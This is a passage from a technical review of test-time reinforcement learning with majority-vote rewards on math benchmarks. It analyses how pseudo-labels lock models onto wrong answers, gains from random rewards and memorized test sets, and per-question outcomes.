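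Over all of MATH-500, training on the vote raised maj@64 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The gap was much smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with the vote and 26.2 points with correct answers. The vote therefore mainly made single responses match the existing majority answer, while correct answers also made the majority answer more accurate.

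The close match between updates therefore holds at each step, but not over the run as a whole. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap. One clue is that the errors at different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the correct gradients. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

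All of these training runs use one Qwen model and last at most 26 steps. Wilson and colleagues ran each reward only twice, and at step 10 the lead of correct answers on the hardest problems was no larger than some differences between runs. The vote's update was also much further from the correct one at that step, with a misdirection of 0.62, and they have no explanation for it.

### A run on a single question

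When a run trains on one question, no other questions can offset a wrong vote, so the wrong label determines the whole update. Across the five models, the average cosine between the gradient from the voted label and the gradient from the correct label on a single question was only 0.5 to 0.6, and that average includes questions where the vote was right.

In a run on one question, the errors would also be related from one step to the next. Wilson and colleagues drew new questions for each batch, whereas a single-question run would repeat the same mistake in roughly the same direction at every step, so errors would accumulate as fast as the signal. This is an inference from their results, since they did not test single-question runs, but they do warn that revisiting the same questions may let errors build up. A run on one question should therefore depend heavily on whether the first vote is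 right, and a wrong first vote could lead to lock-in.

On small test sets, errors may cancel only partly. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the gradient overtakes the question-specific part at a batch of 37 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, 43 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 66 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, which TTRL goes over 80 times. If these estimates carry over to AIME, even an update that uses the entire test set is too small for the errors to cancel fully.

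### Gains from random rewards

Some of the reported gains may have little to do with the vote. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on correct answers. The first version of the abstract also listed gains of 27.1 points for majority voting and 24.1 points for rewarding incorrect labels. On this model and benchmark, majority voting therefore raised accuracy by about six points more than random rewards and three points more than rewarding wrong answers.

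Random rewards can change a model systematically because GRPO's clip limits how far a token's probability can move. Suppose the clip range for the ratio of new to old probability is 0.8 to 1.2, and the algorithm makes several updates on the same rollouts. Once the ratio falls below 0.8, the clip cancels updates that would lower it further, so random rewards raise it on average, and in the same way they lower it once it exceeds 1.2.

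*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it on either side. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability exceeds 1, this token can only leave at the bottom, so the net push is upwards. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens the model was already likely to write.

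One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math models is to reason by writing code that is never run. Shao and colleagues saw its frequency rise from 65% to over 90% during training on uninformative rewards. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other open model families.

The starting score can also be misleadingly low. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post on the same project, an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 compared with Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation, sharply lowers the scores of its base models. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the model already had without the template.

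Clipping does not explain the agreement that Wilson and colleagues measured, because they computed gradients before any weight updates, when clipping has no effect. Clipping may have contributed to the results of their training runs, and they acknowledge that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Gains from memorized benchmarks

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test questions with their answers. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could write the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

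| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two sets are too recent for the models to have learned them in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 2.4% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. This is strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had seen many of the benchmark problems, and Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

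The finding affects the best-known TTRL result. Given the first 60% of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 6 of the 30, and TTRL's gain on that test was about 8 problems. Neither team reports whether the memorized problems are among those the model learned to solve. Wilson and colleagues saw 13 wrong majority answers corrected on MATH-500. Some of those corrections may also have been recalled from pre-training, since they checked for overlap only with their own training questions.

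To keep the model from relying on memorized problems, Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems, each with 5 or 10 calculation steps, and used 700 for training and 300 for validation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with accurate rewards. With random rewards, or rewards for the most common incorrect answer, training was unstable and gave little or no improvement. Performance collapsed quickly when the rewards inverted right and wrong.

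In these experiments, training on uninformative rewards did not teach new arithmetic. The experiments did not test an ordinary majority vote, which is often right and so carries information about correctness.

Researchers disagree on whether memorization explains all the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes them to the effect of clipping on entropy, and argues that its training data are clean because none of the datasets are listed as training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument depends on the list being complete, and it covers the training questions, not the benchmarks used for testing.

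*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues the opposite and traces the recall of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve.

Models other than Qwen are a better test of TTRL's majority vote, because they memorized less and gain less from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards and rewards for incorrect majority answers did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 and eventually lowered its accuracy. TTRL's vote improved the same model. Zuo and colleagues added more models after Shao and colleagues showed how much the choice of model matters. On MATH-500, TTRL raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6%, Ministral-8B-Instruct from 52.4% to 57.8%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct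 from 42.3% to 52.4%.

Mehrish and Vascon reran TTRL with three random seeds on seven models from four developers. Their final MATH-500 score of 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is close to the 63.7% that Zuo and colleagues report. The gains they report over the untrained models are less reliable. They list the untrained Llama model at 48.6% overall but at 5.9% and 4.8% on the two hardest levels, which would require an almost perfect score on the rest.

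Training on the vote therefore improves models that random rewards do not, but by less than the Qwen results suggest. On MATH-500, TTRL added 15 points to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 37 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete more than half of the benchmark's problems from memory.

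## How a question becomes fixed on one answer

In a run on one question or a handful, each question's outcome depends largely on its own rewards, which form a loop. The vote rewards the most common answer, the update makes the model more likely to give that answer, and the answer's lead grows in the next vote.

### The best response to one vote

He and colleagues derive how far a single vote can push the policy. They start from an objective with a KL penalty of weight $b$, which holds the new policy $\pi$ near the current one, $\pi_k$:

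$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

Suppose the rewards stay fixed while training runs all the way to the maximum. At that point, moving a little probability from one response to another no longer improves the objective, so the derivative $r(y) - b\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)} + 1\right)$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

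$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a vote, a response that gives the majority answer earns 1, so its probability grows by the factor $e^{1/b}$ before the division by $Z$. Every other response earns 0 and keeps its old weight. If $p$ is the total probability of responses that end in the majority answer, its best next value is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

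Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/b}$.

Suppose that $b = 1$ and that the policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the correct answer with probability 0.35. The other 0.25 is spread over many stray answers. If the wrong answer wins every vote and each update reaches the optimum, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Stray answers |
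|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The correct answer is still 1.4 times as likely as the stray answers combined, but that no longer matters when the wrong answer has 93%. The wrong answer came to dominate because it started five percentage points ahead of the correct one. If their starting positions had been reversed, the correct answer would have gone from 40% to 93%.

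The compounding occurs in this derivation because each round's KL penalty is measured from the latest policy, so the penalty limits the change in one round but not the total change over many. If it were always measured from the deployed model, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64 however long training went on. A fixed reference helps only if the penalty is strong. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04, which makes $e^{1/b}$ about 72 billion and the optimum practically 1 even with a fixed reference.

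### The convergence theorem

Real updates don't reach this optimum. The algorithm usually takes one gradient step and then samples and votes again. He and colleagues describe the result with a step efficiency $s_k$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the distance to the optimum that update $k$ covers:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + s_k\left(p^*_{k+1} - p_k\right)$$

If each update in the example covers a tenth of the distance, the wrong answer still moves in the same direction but needs eleven updates instead of one to pass 0.64.

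The paper's theorem describes where this process ends under two conditions. The majority answer must stay the same as in the first round, and every update must make real progress. The main text states the second condition as a probability that rises at every step. The proof requires something slightly stronger, that $s_k$ never falls below some fixed positive number, because a probability could otherwise rise forever and still level off at, say, 0.7.

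Under these conditions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, and each update eventually multiplies the remaining probability by a roughly constant factor. If every update reaches the optimum, this factor is $e^{-1/b}$, or about 0.37 for $b = 1$. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor for the same $b$ is about 0.94, so the remaining probability falls tenfold about every 35 updates.

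The theorem also shows that the final policy is the original policy restricted to responses that end in the first majority answer, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. The model can therefore still write many different derivations, in the same proportions as before, but they all reach that answer. Someone who reads several of its responses might mistake the varied reasoning for independent confirmation.

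To check the two conditions, He and colleagues trained separately on four randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answers began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts and rose to 18% to 40% after 10 steps, 80% to 91% after 20, and 98.5% to 99.8% after 50. The answer that began with 7% ended with 99%. All four shares rose at each of the first ten steps, for which the paper lists every value, and no majority answer changed during the run.

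A second experiment kept the rewards fixed. The model answered 1,024 questions eight times each, a single vote on those answers set the rewards, and the model then went through 1,024 updates. The vote share reached 100%, which confirms that enough updates can reach the optimum, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. Ordinary training repeats the vote after each update, so it would not normally push so hard on one set of rewards.

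### How often the majority changes

He et al. use the law of large numbers to justify the condition that the majority is stable. With enough rollouts, the answer that wins the vote is the one the policy is most likely to give. Training makes that answer even more likely, so it keeps winning the vote. They consider the majority reasonably stable even with eight rollouts.

Eight rollouts are too few to reliably show which of two close answers is more probable. In the example where the wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, the correct answer wins a vote among 8 rollouts about 44% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With 64 rollouts, the number used in TTRL, the figure is about 32%, and with 1,024 it is about 3%. The experiment on four problems used 1,024 rollouts, which removed most of the noise that could have changed the majority.

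This suggests taking more rollouts, so that the vote depends less on luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why that doesn't make the labels correct. They separate two sources of error:

- **A wrong underlying majority.** The policy's most probable answer is wrong, so even an infinite number of rollouts would elect it.
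- **Sampling variation.** The rollouts happen to elect an answer other than the policy's most probable one.

Their model has only two possible answers, and each rollout is right with probability $\rho$. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote among $m$ rollouts (an odd number, to avoid ties) differs from the underlying majority. The chance $U$ that the vote is wrong is then

$$U = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the underlying majority is right} \\ 1 - V & \text{if the underlying majority is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with} \quad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

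$V$ shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. This makes the vote more accurate if the underlying majority answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, the vote can produce a correct label only through sampling variation, so more rollouts make a wrong label more likely.

Suppose each rollout is right with probability 0.4. By this formula, the vote is wrong at least 73% of the time with 65 rollouts and at least 99% of the time with 257. The bound is loose for 65 rollouts, where an approximate binomial calculation gives about 95%. A vote among three rollouts is right 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rollout, so in this case adding rollouts lowers the chance of a correct label.

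Averaged over many questions, the error rate of the vote approaches the share of questions with a wrong underlying majority. Training on more questions of the same kind does not lower that share. Wilson and colleagues found that label errors can cancel in the update from a large batch, which is compatible with this result. Cancellation helps the shared weights, but the labels on the affected questions remain wrong.

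The rollouts also don't show which case applies. A 60 to 40 split looks the same whether the 60 are right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong underlying majority generally can't be identified without outside information. Their proposed correction, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore targets sampling variation and makes smaller updates where the vote is split.

The measured effects fit this account. Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to 83 AMC problems with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per vote, and more rollouts made both labels and accuracy steadier. Larger votes therefore help where the model is usually right. On AIME 2025, the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 0.8% accuracy, and almost none of its pseudo-labels were ever correct. Its average vote share still rose throughout the run to nearly 1 while accuracy fell to zero, so an operator without the answers would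 have seen only the rising agreement.

### A contest between two close answers

The theorem of He and colleagues doesn't cover questions on which the leading answer changes during the first few votes. On these questions, chance helps decide which answer the model settles on. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability of each outcome.

They study questions whose answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The model gives each option a score, its *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities, as in the toy policy of the earlier eight-answer example. Each step samples a group of $G$ answers. If $N_a$ of them give answer $a$, the winner is $L$ and its vote share is $f$, the logit of $a$ moves in proportion to

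$$\xi_a = \frac{N_a}{G}\left(\mathbb{1}[a = L] - f\right)$$

This is the policy gradient with the group's average reward subtracted, but without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For the eight answers 204, 204, 204, 113, 113, 25, 540 and 809, the logit of 204 rises by 0.234 units, that of 113 falls by 0.094, and those of 25, 540 and 809 each fall by 0.047. The changes add up to zero.

Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. They kept some runs going for 300 steps, and among the 1,792 questions that had locked in, no other answer overtook the leading one.

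When two answers start with nearly equal probabilities, a small lead for either one tends to grow. Let the gap $\zeta$ be the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When the gap is zero, neither answer is expected to gain on the other, and only the random result of each vote moves them apart. Once one leads, it is more likely to win the next vote, and the gap is expected to grow in proportion to its size.

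Small random differences in the first votes grow as the gap between the leading answers widens, while similar differences later have little effect. In a simulation with ten options, groups of eight and two close leaders, the lead had changed for the last time in 90% of 4,000 runs long before the median run locked in. The option that started in second place won 30% of the time.

Let $\eta$ be the effective step size, $r$ the growth rate of the gap at a tie and $v$ the variance of the random change in the gap per step, in units of $\eta$. If each answer has its own independent logit, the probability that the runner-up wins approaches

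$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right), \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \int_0^\infty v(t)\, e^{-2\int_0^t r(u)\,du}\, dt$$

as the steps get smaller. Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap, and $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The integral adds up the noise of all the votes, and the exponential factor discounts the later ones. Hwang and colleagues call this the lock-in law.

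The smallest case has two answers near a tie and groups of three. A quarter of the votes are unanimous and change nothing. The rest split two to one and move the gap by $4/9$ of a step in either direction. This gives $v = 4/27$ and $r = 1/6$. Both are constant at a tie, so $\bar\sigma^2 = v/(2r) = 4/9$ and $\bar\sigma = 2/3$.

If the two answers start at 52.5% and 47.5%, a log-odds gap of 0.10, the runner-up wins about 23% of the time with a step size of 0.04, 7% with 0.01 and 0.1% with 0.0025. Larger steps let a few early votes decide the outcome, while smaller steps average over many votes and favour the initial leader. If the runner-up is correct, smaller steps therefore make the model less likely to end up with the right answer.

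The law extends to several tied answers. Each answer's starting logit is added to an independent normal error, and the answer with the largest sum wins. For answers that start clearly behind, the chance of winning approaches zero as the steps get smaller, because the most probable answer gains on every other one on average.

### The effect of shared weights

In a real network, the logits of different answers depend on shared weights, so an update that raises the logit of option B also affects those of options A, C and D. Hwang and colleagues describe this with a *kernel*, a matrix $K$ whose entry for two answers measures how much pushing one answer's logit changes the other's. To a first approximation, a step with learning rate $\text{lr}$ changes the logits by $\text{lr}\,K\xi$.

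The trailing options lose votes and get pushed down, which also lowers the two leaders through the kernel. The leader more strongly connected to the trailing options drops further. Hwang and colleagues call this effect *spillover*. Even when the leaders are tied, spillover favors the less strongly connected one. The other needs a lead to have an even chance, so an answer with a small lead can still be the likely loser.

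The corrected probability that the runner-up wins is

$$P_{\text{lin}} = \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B_K}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $B_K$ is the accumulated spillover and $\bar\sigma_K$ is the noise constant recalculated for the kernel. Both follow from the starting logits, the size of the group and a measurement of the kernel before training. When $B_K$ is negative and larger than the lead, the runner-up becomes the favourite.

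Spillover also changes the effect of step size. Smaller steps weaken the noise in the contest but not the spillover. With very small steps, the kernel therefore determines the winner of almost every contest, whichever answer started ahead, unless the initial gap is close to the shifted boundary. The earlier result that small steps favour the leader holds only for independent logits.

An answer that starts behind the two leaders can also win. Hwang and colleagues construct an example in which four answers start at 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%. The fourth answer loses votes, and the kernel turns that loss into a gain for the third, which overtakes both leaders and wins 90% of the simulated runs. A formula for two leaders gives this outcome zero probability, so Hwang and colleagues add a check that flags such questions before training.

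### Predictions tested on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They used 500 ten-option questions for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Each run used a single question and stopped when one letter reached 95%. There were almost 13,000 runs across all settings.

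The 500 questions were chosen so that no letter had reached 95% at the start. On 113 of them (about 23%), the smaller Qwen model's leading letter was wrong and its runner-up right, so switching to the runner-up would have corrected the answer.

The prediction for each run came from 2,000 simulations of the contest, with the kernel fixed at its measured starting value. The simulations were finished before training and used no constants fitted to the results. They were compared with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, which used the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy to predict whether the leader would win. The regression was fitted to outcomes from the same set of runs, but each run was left out of the fit used to predict it.

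They scored the simulation and the logistic model with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The simulation scored between 0.117 and 0.159 across the groups of single-question runs. The logistic model was worse by 0.057 to 0.084 in each group, even though it had seen outcomes. The comparison leaves out runs for which the simulation gave the leader a chance below 1% or above 99%, so it covers only contests that were open according to the theory.

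The next table shows how much of this success depends on the kernel. It gives Brier scores for the simulation, the formula $P_{\text{lin}}$, and the simpler law that ignores spillover, on the runs that passed the check for a third answer. The last row pools runs with different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Runs | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Law without spillover |
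|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, other optimizers | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.218 |

Without spillover, the law's predictions were barely better than chance for Qwen2.5-1.5B and worse than chance for Llama. To fit the outcomes, its step size would have to be 12 to 40 times the true one. For these two models, the connections between answers therefore mattered about as much as the initial lead and the random variation in the votes. They mattered less for Qwen2.5-7B, where the typical shift from spillover was 0.22 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with 0.73 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.12 for Llama.

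The predicted probabilities rank the questions well, but they were somewhat too extreme for the two small models and too cautious for Qwen2.5-7B. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated. The check for a third answer flagged 0.5% to 14% of the runs, depending on the group. In the flagged runs with at least three close letters, a third letter won 31% to 61% of the time.

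### Questions trained together

Test-time training usually adapts one set of weights to many questions, so each question's contest also feels the updates from the others. Hwang and colleagues trained 448 sets of 2 to 64 questions with shared weights. The update from one other question moved a gap by 28% to 29% as much as the question's own update did. As the set grew, the question's own share of the total push on its gap shrank:

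| Questions in the set | Share of the push from the question's own update |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 24% |
| 64 | 8% |

In sets of 64 questions, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. A simulation that included the connections between questions had predicted 67%. Training questions together therefore overturns more initial leads, which helps when the leader is wrong and hurts when it is right. The theory predicts the winning letter from the logits and the kernel, neither of which contains the correct answer.

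This qualifies the argument of Wilson and colleagues, who found that updates from other questions mostly point in a useful direction in large batches of mathematics problems. In the multiple-choice experiments, such updates also spread chance outcomes. A question that becomes fixed early keeps pushing the others towards its own randomly chosen answer, so the outcomes in a set become correlated. The formula with spillover treats them as independent, and its predictions became increasingly overconfident as the sets grew.

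Hwang and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find questions whose outcome is still open before training starts, and directing extra exploration or human labels to those questions. A prediction that the leading answer will almost certainly win is no reason to trust that answer, because a confident wrong answer gets the same prediction.

### From letters to written reasoning

These tests cover single-token answers from a fixed list of ten letters. In a mathematics problem with written reasoning, an answer has no logit of its own. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the derivations that lead to it, and an update that rewards one derivation also changes the probability of others with similar steps, including some that lead to different answers. New answers can also appear during training. The kernel for such a question would have to connect a practically unlimited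 number of responses. Hwang and colleagues leave free-form answers and long reasoning as open questions.

Their training also had no clipping and no KL penalty. Their theory held the kernel at its starting value, but in the runs it grew late in training, so questions became fixed on one answer sooner than predicted. Typical TTRL implementations differ on several of these points. They use GRPO's clipped updates and often an optimizer with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and which the theory also doesn't cover.

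The experiment by He and colleagues on four MATH-500 problems supports the feedback loop for written reasoning, but it doesn't test how likely each answer is to win when the leading answers are nearly tied.

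## What happens to individual questions during a run

A benchmark average can hide much of what changes during a run, because a question that goes from wrong to right offsets one that goes from right to wrong. Several groups have therefore tracked individual questions. Their results bear on whether the first majority answer usually takes over and whether test-time training teaches a model anything new.

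### Twenty-five questions trained separately

In a run on a single question, no other question affects the weights. The closest experiment is by He and colleagues, who picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, for 100 passes with eight rollouts. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, computed from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so there was no vote. During training they tracked whether the model's greedy answer was right and whether the rollout with the highest reward was right.

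On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in its answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Whether a problem improved seems to have depended on whether its highest-reward rollout was correct. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward rollout was usually right, and training moved the greedy answer towards it. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

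The sample is small, and three changes in 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The greedy answer can also differ from the majority answer, so a greedy answer that becomes right may only be matching a majority answer that was already right. An entropy reward also keeps changing the model after all the rollouts agree, whereas a majority-vote reward does not. The experiment is still the best available guide to a single-question run, and it mostly shows sharpening.

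### Right answers that lose the vote

When a majority vote sets the reward, much depends on how often the majority answer is wrong. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured this on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

Two other studies allow rough estimates of how often the majority answer is wrong. Results from Wilson and colleagues imply that, before test-time training, the majority answer from Qwen3-4B-Base is wrong on 49% of the hardest MATH-500 problems and about 17% of the rest. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B and then took a vote among 32 responses to each question. The majority was wrong on 35% of AMC questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

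Training appears to widen the gap in scores between easy and hard questions. In the results Liao and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 3.6 points higher on the easiest level of MATH-500 than on the hardest before training, and 48 points higher after TTRL.

The majority answer can be wrong either because none of the responses is right or because the right answer got fewer votes. Shen and colleagues separate these cases by checking whether any of the 32 responses is right. This report uses *coverage* for the share of questions with at least one right response. Subtracting majority accuracy from coverage gives the share of questions on which a right answer was sampled but outvoted. The table gives their figures for Qwen3-1.7B on 40 AMC questions, in percent.

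| | Single response right | Majority right | Coverage | Sampled but outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 22.5 |
| After TTRL | 56.1 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 12.5 |
| After training with correct answers | 64.6 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 15.0 |

Before training, at least one of the 32 responses was right on 36 of the 40 questions, but the right answer was outvoted on 9 of those. After TTRL, it was outvoted on only 5, but majority accuracy also fell by one question. The number of outvoted answers dropped because right answers disappeared from the samples, leaving only 31 questions with at least one right response. These results come from one run on a small test, and a single right answer in 32 may be a lucky guess, but training with the correct answers did not cause the same loss.

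Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a more extreme case. After TTRL on the same 40 questions, 49.5% of its responses were right and coverage was 50.0%. In 32 attempts per question, the model therefore answered 20 questions correctly about 99% of the time and never got the other 20 right. Training with correct answers gave a coverage of 95%, so the model could probably have found the right answers to most of the questions it missed.

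Shen and colleagues also counted reward errors throughout training. A *false positive* is a wrong response that earns a reward because it matches a wrong majority answer, and a *false negative* is a right response that earns nothing because it differs from the majority answer.

| Model and benchmark | False positives | False negatives | Share of rewarded responses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
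| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 4,363 | 1,116 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 27,737 | 1,084 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 14,571 | 221 | 48% |

For the Qwen model, false positives made up about 80% of all reward errors over the run and 82% in the last 15 updates. When the vote was wrong, the wrong answer had on average about four times as many votes as the right one. For Llama on AMC, the wrong answer had 66 times as many, so by the time most of these errors occurred, the model was hardly producing the right answer.

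Reward accuracy did not rise during training. For the Qwen model, it was 94.67% in the first 15 updates and 94.21% in the last 15. Most of the incorrect rewards reinforced wrong answers.

One example from Shen and colleagues asks for the smallest integer in the domain of $\sqrt{x-1}/(x-2)$. The expression is defined for every $x \ge 1$ except 2, so the answer is 1. A common wrong answer is 3, which would be right if the denominator had to be positive. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 3 in all 32 samples. After training with their method, it answered 1 in 24 of 32. Shen and colleagues chose this example because the two methods gave such different results, so it is not typical.

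### Questions that get better and questions that get worse

Lin and colleagues followed every question through TTRL runs with three models on four mathematics benchmarks. For each question they recorded the fraction of responses that were correct, which they call label accuracy. (Zuo and colleagues use the same term for the share of questions with a correct pseudo-label.) They categorized each question by its initial label accuracy, averaged over the first three checkpoints, and its final label accuracy, averaged over the last five.

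| Category | Initial fraction right | Final fraction right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 |
| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 below the initial value |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | More than 0.15 below the initial value |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | Any other value |
| Always wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 |

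Lin and colleagues pooled the three models' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 and classified 44.5% of questions as "always right", 0.7% as "learned" and 21.6% as "degraded". The abstract describes the degraded questions as problems "corrupted from correct to incorrect", but the appendix uses a looser definition. A question whose share of right responses falls from 90% to 65% counts as degraded, although a vote would still give the right answer. It also counts as "always right", so the categories overlap.

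The definition of "learned" is much stricter. A question that rises from 20% correct responses to 100% counts as "marginal stable". Early gains can also go uncounted, because any progress before the third checkpoint raises the initial value. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet only 0.4% of the questions counted as learned. The ratio that Lin and colleagues emphasize, 31 degraded questions for each learned one, therefore results partly from the thresholds.

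The pooled figure also depends heavily on one model. The three models and 530 questions make 1,590 cases, and 21.6% of these is about 343. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of them. Broken down by model and benchmark, the percentages look like this:

| Model and benchmark | Always right | Learned | Degraded | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
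| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 24.1 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 63.0 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 76.7 |

For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, only 0.8% of questions degraded and 0.4% were learned. Lin and colleagues conclude that damage is worst when a benchmark is moderately too hard for the model, because a vote on a very hard one, they say, rarely produces a false consensus. But when Wang, Wang and colleagues adapted a weak Qwen model to AIME 2025, its average vote share rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell to zero. A simpler explanation for the lower damage on very hard benchmarks is that a question cannot degrade unless the model can answer it at the start.

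On MATH-500, the fraction of correct responses to degraded questions fell by an average of 0.63 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average degraded question therefore ended with at most 37% correct responses for Llama and 43% for Qwen. This means many degraded questions probably lost a correct majority.

These numbers do not fit the accuracies in the same paper. The definitions and average changes of the categories limit Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 after TTRL to about 31%, but Lin and colleagues report a pass@1 of 52.1%, up from 43.9%. The same calculation gives at most 72% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with a reported 81.0%. The categories leave no room for gains large enough to offset the losses, so the discrepancy is not explained by Lin and colleagues' argument that average accuracy conceals the damage. Either the category figures and the accuracies come from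 different kinds of responses, or one set is wrong. The 53.8% is therefore uncertain, although Shen and colleagues' data also show Llama models losing right answers.

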